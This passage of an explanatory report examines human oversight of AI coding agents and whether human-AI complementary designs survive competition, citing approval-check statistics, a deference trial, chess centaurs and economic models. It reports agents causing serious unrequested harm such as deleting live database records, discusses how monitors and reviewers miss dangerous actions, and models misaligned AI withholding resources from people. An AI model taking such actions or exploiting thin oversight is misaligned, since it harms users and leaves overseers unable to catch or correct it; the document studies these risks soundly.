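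Fewer prompts might help a great deal, because people catch a smaller share of dangers when dangers are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the check performs as it did in the March tests. It would flag about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these 48, one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. But the person would never see the two dangerous actions the check missed, and could still approve some of the eight it flagged.

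### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

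These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% is 63 harmful ones. If they flag 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs give them more to flag, 2.4% is 72. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The flagging rates could just as well differ in the other direction, and the company's article does not report them.

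Users also chose their own mode. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session involves live systems. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence for the check than the experiment is.

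### Why do people reject plans but not actions?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

A plan might include moving customers' addresses into a new database and deleting the old one. The user may know that the billing department still needs the old database, and can say so before work begins. A request for a single action might show only a line of code that deletes files matching some pattern. To judge it, the user has to work out which files match and why Claude is trying to delete them. The user may also have approved 40 harmless requests already that morning.

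Users may reject a good plan just because they prefer another approach. Plans probably also deserve rejection more often than single commands do. The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it does not show how many dangerous plans they catch.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

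People who knew the subject of their task well also delegated more. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users the model rated as experts, compared with about five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that people can hand over much of the execution and still get good results if they understand what the work is for.

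### Do experienced users supervise less?

Experience with Claude Code seems to change how people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

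The company attributes this to people switching from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Like Baum and Laux, the company thinks that being "on the loop" in this way, rather than "in the loop", can still be effective oversight.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it looks. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by rejecting a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same study, concludes from the figures that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

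In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. That could be enough if Claude rarely needs correcting, but the study did not measure how many errors users failed to notice.

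Anthropic later called relying on users to interrupt an agent fallible, because they have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when it goes off course. It expects noticing to get harder as agents write more complex commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents.

### Did people leave the loop or move to a better place in it?

Most people who use auto mode are out of the loop for individual actions, or on the loop only while they watch. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes. Nobody supervised its actions overnight, but the engineer could still decide whether to accept the changes.

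Reviewing results instead of actions saves attention only if people can keep up with the results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

Planning seems a better stage for people to be involved, since they know what they want and the automated check often misjudges it. But they may defer to the agent during planning too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to evaluate a policy and recommend whether to expand or end it. For four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts did not know this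 and chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

More than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts might have resisted a bad suggestion. But the trial shows that people can formally make planning decisions that the agent largely determines. The finding that users make 70% of planning decisions may therefore overstate their influence.

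The case against approving every action is strong, because people caught so little that they lost little protection when they stopped. The evidence that they now do something more useful is weaker. In the most promising examples, users still approve a few consequential actions. The Gusto engineer approves changes to live systems, and a manager at the health technology company Garner Health approves messages to other people. Such requests are rare enough to get someone's full attention, and that person usually has information that the check lacks, such as whether a colleague is expecting the message. However, Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and neither they nor the company's studies measured how many errors people catch when they approve only the most consequential actions.

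## Do complementary designs survive competition?

Even when an AI system makes good use of a person, the firm using it still has to pay that person. Suppose ten accounting firms use an AI agent to prepare tax returns, and each employs an accountant who knows the clients and corrects the agent's mistakes. One firm could save $80,000 a year by dismissing its accountant. If the extra mistakes drove away clients worth $100,000 in profit, the firm would keep the accountant. If the mistakes reduced profit by only $50,000, the firm would gain $30,000 by dismissing the accountant, and its rivals would have the same reason to dismiss theirs.

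A complementary design is stable if no firm gains by removing the person while its rivals keep theirs. A firm can remove the person's contribution without dismissing anyone, for example by leaving an accountant's name on tax returns but allowing only 30 seconds to check each one. Whether a design is stable is a separate question from whether it is good. An accountant who is well worth the salary may still lose the job if most of the harm from a wrong return falls on the client, who discovers it years later.

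### Human and computer teams in chess

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes eight "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, which were open to people, chess programs and mixed teams. In a mixed team, known as a centaur, the person and the program both analysed the position and the person chose the move. Centaurs consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human player.

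*Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes a 2010 remark by former world chess champion Garry Kasparov that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working could beat a strong computer. But according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov recalled that the person's role changed as the programs improved. People at first handled strategy and left tactics to the computer, then increasingly did "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted their plans.

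Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study why such a team might lose its advantage. They paired a program trained to play like a good human with one that had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. The table shows the share of points each arrangement won over 1,000 games against another engine, with a draw counting as half a point.

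| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Human-like program alone | 40% |
| Self-taught program alone | 35% |
| Both, with a strong chess engine as manager | Up to 50% |
| Both, with a manager trained to recognise which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| Both, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

They then paired the same human-like program with stronger and stronger partners. The pair still did better than the stronger partner alone at the smallest gap in strength, but at the two larger gaps it did not, with either the chess engine or the trained manager. The simulating manager still produced large gains, so the weaker partner must still have had the better move in some important positions, which the other managers failed to identify. This fits the override condition described earlier, which requires a person to be more selective about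 overriding the AI as it improves.

Part of the simulating manager's advantage came from predicting the opponent's replies, which no real player can do. A person might also learn from their partner, which the human-like program could not do. More recent research on real players adds little. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found that relatively few looked at collaboration between people and AI.

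The human in a centaur (a human-AI team) plays for nothing or for a share of the prize. A company has to pay wages, so it may profit from removing the person even when the team still does slightly better than the AI alone.

### The Turing Trap

Computer scientists set out to reproduce many human abilities, including playing chess. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, managers and governments have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and too little to build machines that extend what people can do.

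Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers can replace a person with a machine at one task without reorganising the business, and can easily measure the saving. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget. The United States also encourages automation by taxing labour much more heavily than equipment.

The trap is political as well as economic. People whose work is indispensable can demand a share of what they produce and a say in decisions. Much of this bargaining power comes from knowledge in their heads, which an employer can't own or transfer. Once that knowledge is built into a machine, the machine's owner gains the power, and workers who have lost it have no way to get it back.

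Brynjolfsson thinks that extending human abilities creates more value in the long run. If inventors had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of free pots and tunics but no modern medicine. Even if he is right, complementary designs may not survive competition, because the firm that keeps its staff pays their wages, while the benefits of a new kind of work may go to customers, workers and other companies.

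Brynjolfsson also doubted that machines would soon replace whole jobs. He and two colleagues had earlier examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates today's AI agents. Even if it still holds, it is only partly reassuring, because a firm can take the person out of one step, such as checking tax returns, without automating the rest of an accountant's job.

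Machines that imitate people don't necessarily replace everyone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy where workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to managers who know more. Adding an AI that copies a person with a given level of knowledge always makes some people in the model more valuable and others less. If computing power is plentiful enough to be free, the AI attempts every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to people who know more. This design would be complementary and stable, but fewer people would qualify for the work each time the AI learned more. The model also assumes that the AI passes on the problems it can't solve, whereas many AI errors look like correct answers.

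### Three models of competition

Three economics papers from 2026 model how far firms will automate, and they reach different answers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026) studies the cost of making AI accurate enough to work alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) and *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) study what happens to sales when firms replace workers who are also customers. The answers differ mainly because the papers assume different things about what a person adds.

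| Model | What a person adds | Is it stable to keep people? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The part of the work that would cost too much to automate | Yes, as long as near-perfect AI costs more than it saves |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Nothing that AI can't do equally well | No, once enough firms compete |
| Banerjee and Wang | Extra profit from each customer | Yes, if automation would save little enough payroll |

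### When near-perfect accuracy costs too much

Li and colleagues start from the finding that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm may therefore do best to buy a fairly good system and pay people to do the rest of the work.

Suppose an insurer pays people $200,000 a year to assess photographs of damaged cars. The numbers in the table are invented, and each total includes the AI and the people who do the remaining work.

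| Share of work AI takes over | Cost of the AI | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 10 share the AI | Total per firm if 100 share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 80% | $30,000 | $70,000 | $43,000 | $40,300 |
| 95% | $90,000 | $100,000 | $19,000 | $10,900 |
| All | $250,000 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |

An insurer that builds its own system should automate 80% of the work. It has no reason to go further even if its rivals do, because automating the last 20% costs far more than it saves. But if ten insurers share one system, the cheapest choice is to automate 95% of the work, and if a hundred share it, the cheapest choice is to automate all of it.

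Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, using 420 tasks from 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. They found that a firm acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of those tasks, mostly by partial automation. When firms shared a system, the figure rose sharply, and the firms that adopted it typically automated the large majority of the task.

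Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their own results on cost sharing make that optimism hard to justify, because most firms now rent AI from a few large developers who spread the cost over many customers. The conclusion is more convincing where a firm needs more accuracy than a general AI model provides and would have to pay for its own data and training. Li and colleagues also assume that people do the remaining work properly, however little of it is left.

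### When rivals bear the cost

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave accuracy aside and look at demand. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI can do the same work for $70, so a firm saves $30 by automating the job. The worker recovers 20% of the lost pay through other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. The industry's lost sales are

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × $100 = $40

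Here *w* is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that workers recover, and λ is the share of income they spend on the industry's products.

Suppose automating a job saves a firm $30 but reduces sales across its industry by $40. If one company made up the whole industry, it would keep the worker, since it would lose $40 to save $30. With ten equal firms, the one that automates saves $30 and bears only $4 of the lost sales, while the other nine bear the other $36. Each firm therefore automates. Once all ten have done so, each has saved $30 and lost $40 per job it automated, so they all make less profit than if they had kept their workers.

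Complementary designs are unstable here because each firm gains by automating whether or not its rivals do. Promises of restraint would not help, since each firm would still profit by breaking its own. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage its automation causes. AI that produces more than a person also makes it worse. Each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by adopting it, but when they all adopt it, market shares stay the same.

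In the full model, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms may stop before they have replaced everyone, but they still automate too much. In one illustrative example with many competing firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

The result depends on workers not recovering their lost pay. If they quickly found jobs that paid as well, sales would not fall and the problem would disappear. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are unlikely to recover their pay, because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of income in the past. They acknowledge that in an economy without frictions, spending that one industry loses could return through others, but give reasons to expect it would not.

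For complementary designs, the more important assumption in the basic model is that AI and people produce the same output, so a person never improves the result. The model explains why firms might replace workers too fast, but it can't show whether they would replace someone whose contribution customers value.

### When both outcomes are possible

In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm that keeps a full team makes more profit from each customer because people can tailor a service, verify it and answer for it. An automated firm earns less per customer but has a smaller payroll. Four quantities determine which is better when wages are fixed.

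- *d* is the share of the team that automation displaces.
- κ (kappa) is the extra profit, before payroll, that a firm with a full team makes from each dollar of demand in its market.
- μ (mu) is the share of wages that workers spend in the local market.
- *q* is the size of the market when every firm keeps its people, divided by the payroll of a full team.

Suppose κ = 0.3, μ = 0.5 and *q* = 2, and a full team costs each firm $1 million a year. If every firm keeps its people, the market is worth $2 million to each, and the people bring in an extra 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. A firm gains by automating only if that saves more than $600,000 of payroll, so keeping people is stable as long as

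d < κq = 0.6

If all the other firms have automated, their former workers have less to spend, and the market shrinks by μ*d* times the payroll. A firm would then keep a full team only if κ(*q* − μ*d*) > *d*, which gives

d < κq / (1 + κμ) = 0.6 / 1.15 ≈ 0.52

Firms keep their people below 52% and automate above 60%, regardless of what other firms do. Between 52% and 60%, each firm does best by doing what the others do.

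| Share of team displaced | Payroll saved by automating | Extra profit from people if others keep theirs | Extra profit from people if others automate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $540,000 | Everyone keeps people |
| 55% | $550,000 | $600,000 | $517,500 | Either |
| 70% | $700,000 | $600,000 | $495,000 | Everyone automates |

At 55%, a complementary design is stable by the definition used here, since a firm that automated alone would lose $50,000. But the design could still collapse if enough firms automated, perhaps because they expected the others to. Once about 61% had automated, the market would have shrunk enough for the rest to gain by following, and no firm would then gain by rehiring on its own.

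The range in which both outcomes are possible is probably narrower than in this example, which uses a larger κ than any of Banerjee and Wang's scenarios. Their central case sets κ at 0.15 and gives a range of only 36% to 39%. The range shrinks further if wages fall when firms automate, because a team then costs less to rebuild.

If displaced workers found other local jobs at the same pay, the market would not shrink. The lower limit would rise to 60%, and firms would no longer need to guess what the others will do. But if κ were zero or negative, automation would outcompete complementary designs however few people it displaced. Whether complementary designs survive therefore depends much more on κ than on the effect of lost wages. Banerjee and Wang did not measure κ, but chose plausible values based on profit margins across the economy.

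### Would taxes or subsidies help?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the problem. The tax should equal the sales that other firms lose as a result, which is $36 in the example with ten firms. A firm that automated a job would save $30 but lose $4 in sales and pay $36 in tax, so it would keep the worker.

| Policy | Effect on excessive automation |
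|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | Removes it |
| Retraining | Reduces it, by helping workers recover their pay |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces it, because workers spend part of what they receive |
| Agreements between firms | Reduce it at best, because firms outside the agreement still automate |
| Tax on profits | None: it takes the same share of profit whether or not a firm automates |
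| Universal basic income | None: it supports spending but doesn't change what a firm gains by automating |

The ranking applies only while firms automate more than would maximise their combined profit. If AI became so cheap that replacing everyone maximised that profit, there would be no excess automation for the tax to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then tax profits to pay for a basic income.

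Banerjee and Wang also favour paying firms that keep people, or taxing those that automate, to reflect how keeping people benefits everyone else. They add a temporary subsidy for places where firms have already automated and none wants to rehire first. In the example with 55% displacement, slightly more than $32,500 a year per firm would be enough to start the recovery. The government could stop paying once about 39% of firms employed people again, although it might have to continue for longer if firms expected the recovery to fail. They recommend no subsidy where automation is better for the local economy as a whole.

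Both proposals reward firms for employing people, whether or not they make use of them. An accounting firm could collect the subsidy for an accountant who approves every return without reading it. Banerjee and Wang's suggestion that governments buy "human-verified services" comes closer to supporting a complementary design, but only if the buyer tests whether the verification finds errors, for instance by planting some. The tax would also be hard to administer, because officials would have to determine how many jobs each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think officials could make a rough estimate from payroll and purchasing records.

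### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some idea of κ in one small market. In three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed simple computer games and sold them. Each designer started with a plain game, such as a version of Tetris, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single instruction to the same agent, with no person involved and no chance to test the result.

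Other participants then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of the plain one. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they paid a randomly drawn price if it was below their limit.

In the first study, people offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by AI alone and $0.37 for games designed by a person with AI. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Buyers rated the professionals' games above those by the first study's amateurs, but still preferred games designed by AI alone, which they found more fun, creative and polished. There was no small group of outstanding human designers whose games beat the AI's best.

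Labeling games as human-designed did not help them compete. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the designer made no difference either. The labels did give buyers new information, because those who saw no labels could not tell the two kinds of game apart.

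Games with a human designer earned less from each buyer even before counting the designer's pay, so κ was negative in Banerjee and Wang's terms. A firm in this market would therefore gain by removing the person, whatever its rivals did. But before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. This overconfidence might keep people in a process, but only until a competitor tried doing without them.

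The experiment is a fair test of two common hopes, that people have better taste than AI and that customers will pay extra for human work. If anything, it favoured the human designers, who could test their games and came from the same population as the first study's buyers. But they spent minutes rather than months on each game and had no information that the AI lacked. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that the results extend to markets with stars, such as music, where fans may care about a particular artist.

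There was also no need for a person to verify the games or take the blame if one went wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tax returns or medical scans, where a person's value depends more on catching errors than on taste.

### Accountability, tacit knowledge and slow change

Accountability could make κ positive where taste does not. A client may pay more for a tax return if an accountant will answer for it, since an AI agent can't be fined or lose a licence. But the client is then paying for someone to take the blame, which the accountant can do without reading the return. Unless mistakes cost the firm enough to make checking worthwhile, competition will favour firms whose accountants sign without checking, so accountability may preserve the accountant's job without giving them anything to contribute.

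Li and colleagues expect work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down, to remain less attractive to automate. A caseworker who knows how local employers pay their staff can correct an agent that has only the payslips. But a good complementary design records those corrections, and after a few thousand of them the office may have enough examples to train an agent that no longer needs the caseworker. A person's advantage lasts longer where the facts keep changing or the person has to go and find them, for example by asking a claimant whether her brother has moved out.

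Even firms that would gain by removing people may take a long time to do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. Regulation, professional norms and inertia all slow that change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of them, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control.

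A complementary design isn't stable in the sense used here if it survives only because change is slow. A hospital that could save money by removing a radiologist may keep one only because it hasn't acted yet. The delay can still be valuable if it gives the hospital time to find out what the radiologist contributes. Kapoor and colleagues themselves don't want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake, and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

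They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If the gap persists, people will have the most to contribute in open-ended work such as research, strategy and difficult legal advice.

Customers also find it hardest to judge quality in that kind of work. Someone can tell within a minute whether a game is fun, but may not learn for years that a contract has a flaw a good lawyer would have caught. Customers who can't see the difference have little reason to pay for it, so competition could push lawyers out even where they improve the contract.

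## How does competition change what overseers can do?

Even when overseers keep their jobs, competition can leave them with less time, less reason to take care, fewer trained successors and less power to refuse. A law firm, for example, can keep its lawyers but give each of them ten times as many contracts to check. There is some direct evidence for the effect on time, but the case for the other effects rests mainly on economic models and political argument.

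### Less time for each case

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case can get through 960 cases in eight hours without a break. If an AI agent produces more than that, the reviewer has to rush or leave some cases unread.

| Cases a day | Share one person can review | Reviewers needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | 100% | 1 |
| 9,600 | 10% | 10 |
| 96,000 | 1% | 100 |

If one reviewer could read all of a firm's output and that output grew a hundredfold, the firm would have to pay 100 reviewers to keep reading everything, while a rival might still pay one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the results depends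 on human time. As the gap between these costs widens, firms find it profitable to release unverified work, because they keep the gains and other people bear much of the risk.

The problem is less severe if a computer can do some of the checking. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of checking that gets done when people are short of time:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / L

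Here *m* is the share of checking that a computer can do, *V* is the time reviewers have, and *L* is the time they need for the rest. Suppose a computer does a fifth of the checking on every case, and the reviewer's part still takes 30 seconds. The share of checking that gets done falls to 28% when output grows tenfold and 21% when it grows a hundredfold. If a computer can do all the checking, the share stays at 100%.

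Software projects show some of this pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased how much code they submitted by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they left roughly half as many comments per thousand lines. They reviewed less than 30% of changes from accounts that submit code in very large volumes, down from about half. Among projects that were active throughout, the share was about 40%.

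Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, because longer changes may contain more routine code and programmers who check their work with AI may leave fewer mistakes to comment on.

Some projects have also become stricter about review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects that used AI agents accepted all of the agents' changes without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. However, the reviewer may be another AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 13,000 agent-written changes with a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of them, and people alone reviewed 10%. People may have read other changes without commenting.

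Reviewers can sometimes keep up with a growing workload. Gan found that ICLR, a large AI conference, has provided about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite its growth, although reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. A conference can ask people who submit papers to review, so its supply of reviewers can grow with its workload, but an AI agent that writes more code doesn't increase the number of programmers available to read it.

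### Less reward for care

Overseers who have enough time also need a reason to use it well. An employer usually sees only whether a case turns out well, not how carefully someone checked it. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models what happens when AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier.

In their model, careful work always succeeds, while careless work succeeds with probability *q*. The employer pays for success and cannot fine a worker for failure. To make care worthwhile, the employer has to pay at least

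(effort of careful work − effort of careless work) / (1 − q)

Suppose a day of good reviewing is worth $400 to a firm, and a careless reviewer gets a good result on 80% of days. Measured in money, the reviewer's effort is $100 a day for careful work and $60 for careless work. The firm must therefore pay at least $40 / 0.2, or $200, for care. An AI assistant then reduces the effort to $90 for careful work and $30 for careless work. The job is easier, but the wage needed to reward care rises to $60 / 0.2, or $300.

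If the reviewer's next best option is worth $95 a day, the firm would have to pay $125 a day for careful work, which is $95 to match that option plus $30 for the effort. The firm could instead accept careless work.

| Daily average | Careful, before AI | Careful, with AI | Careless, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $400 | $400 | $320 |
| Pay | $200 | $300 | $125 |
| Firm's profit | $200 | $100 | $195 |
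| Reviewer's pay minus effort | $100 | $210 | $95 |

With AI, the firm makes more profit from careless work than from careful work, so it stops paying for care. Both the firm and the reviewer are $5 a day worse off than before AI. The firm might prefer to do without the assistant, but Fahn and colleagues point out that managers often can't stop people from using AI. They cite a survey in which workers at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools, although only about 40% of companies bought an official subscription.

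Competition in this model is for jobs, not customers. People with poor alternatives will accept lower pay, which makes careless jobs more attractive to firms. If careful jobs become less profitable, firms may also advertise fewer vacancies, which makes workers' alternatives even worse.

The result depends on AI saving more effort on careless work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most. They did not test it on people who oversee AI. The result also depends on how well the firm can detect carelessness. Suppose the firm plants errors and pays reviewers for catching them, and a careless reviewer catches them on only half of days. The wage needed to reward care falls to $60 / 0.5, or $120. The firm must still pay $185 to attract someone to the careful job, but it would make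 $215 a day before the cost of planting errors, so it would choose careful review.

### Fewer people who learn the work

Careful reviewers eventually retire, and people who rely on AI as beginners may not learn enough to replace them. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) explains why firms might let this happen. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts and researching precedents. A firm that automates this work saves their wages immediately, but much of the loss falls on other firms that would have hired them later as senior lawyers, so no single firm has enough reason to take it into account.

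Cheaper AI can also help senior staff create new kinds of work, which gives juniors more to learn from. In the model, an economy where people learn a lot on the job can therefore settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new work and faster learning. In the other, it leads firms to automate more entry-level tasks until juniors learn nothing, an outcome Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Firms make about the same profit in both, so workers bear almost all the losses from the trap.

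Afrouzi and colleagues advise against a general tax on AI, because it would also discourage firms from creating new work. They would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new tasks. Their model does not show which of the two states real economies are heading for.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior experts, of whom 3.3% leave each year, and juniors take ten years to qualify. If firms halve junior hiring today, the profession will still have 1,000 experts in ten years, but about 860 in twenty and 760 in thirty. An employer that hires more juniors only once the shortage appears would then wait another ten years for them to qualify.

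The evidence so far concerns only the first step, a fall in junior employment, and nobody can yet test whether such a fall would lead to worse oversight. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Gan cites other research in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing, once researchers account for remote work. Gan also compared younger and older workers and found no significant effect, but could not observe hiring.

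### Less power to refuse

An overseer also needs to be able to object and have the objection matter. Suppose a government orders a benefits office to reject valid claims to save money. If 500 caseworkers process the claims, some may refuse, strike or tell a journalist, and the office cannot run without them. If AI agents process the claims and five people oversee them, the government can easily replace anyone who objects.

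Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot function without human work and thought. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate people and keep their cooperation. States funded by oil need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other states could become more like these. Elections and oversight boards might continue but have little control over the AI systems that carry out policy.

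Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would correct another. Companies could use their profits from AI to lobby against regulation. If the government taxed those profits and shared them out, people would depend on it for their income while it depended less on them.

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own capital after their labour lost its value. AI would earn its owners income that governments could tax. The more likely result, it argues, is that a few owners and officials would hold most of the power. They would probably lose that power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its owners did not share. If AI were aligned, they could ask it for honest advice and agree on how to keep control. The critique adds that society could respond to a gradual problem as it developed, and that a well-aligned AI might make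 better decisions than people do. Even if all this is right, ordinary caseworkers and citizens could still lose the power to object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance it would provoke. People who expect to lose their influence may organise while they still have it. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

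*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to work out when people could rely on AI's need for them. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that cared nothing for people would gain by leaving them that tenth only if losing their help would cut its output by more than a tenth. Once it needed no help, people could keep their share only if they could inflict a loss greater than a tenth of what the AI could produce. On this view, laws protect people only while someone can enforce them against AI.

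Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AI will eventually stop needing people. If it does, people would depend on AI being aligned with them. But if AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as someone reliably detects and penalises the misaligned ones. So critics who expect aligned AI to protect people's interests are still relying on effective oversight.

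### Can people oversee AI without doing the work?

Competition threatens oversight less if people do not have to read everything AI produces. They can limit what it may do, approve its plans, audit a sample of its work or use another AI to help review it. A shop can cap refunds at $200 whether its agent handles 100 claims a day or 100,000. Judging by users of coding agents, people also seem to engage more with plans than with single actions, and one plan can cover thousands of actions.

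These methods still take human effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that even with perfect automatic checking, people must still specify what they want. A computer could confirm that every refund follows the shop's policy, but someone has to decide what the policy should be when the shop starts selling concert tickets. This work grows with how much is new, so rapid growth in routine cases adds little to it.

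### How many cases does an audit need?

If a share *p* of cases contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's cases contain errors, an auditor has to review 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. At 30 seconds each, that takes about two and a half hours, whether the agent produces 9,600 cases a day or 96,000. A firm could therefore increase its output tenfold without paying for more auditing.

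| Error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them would need 598 cases at the 1% rate.

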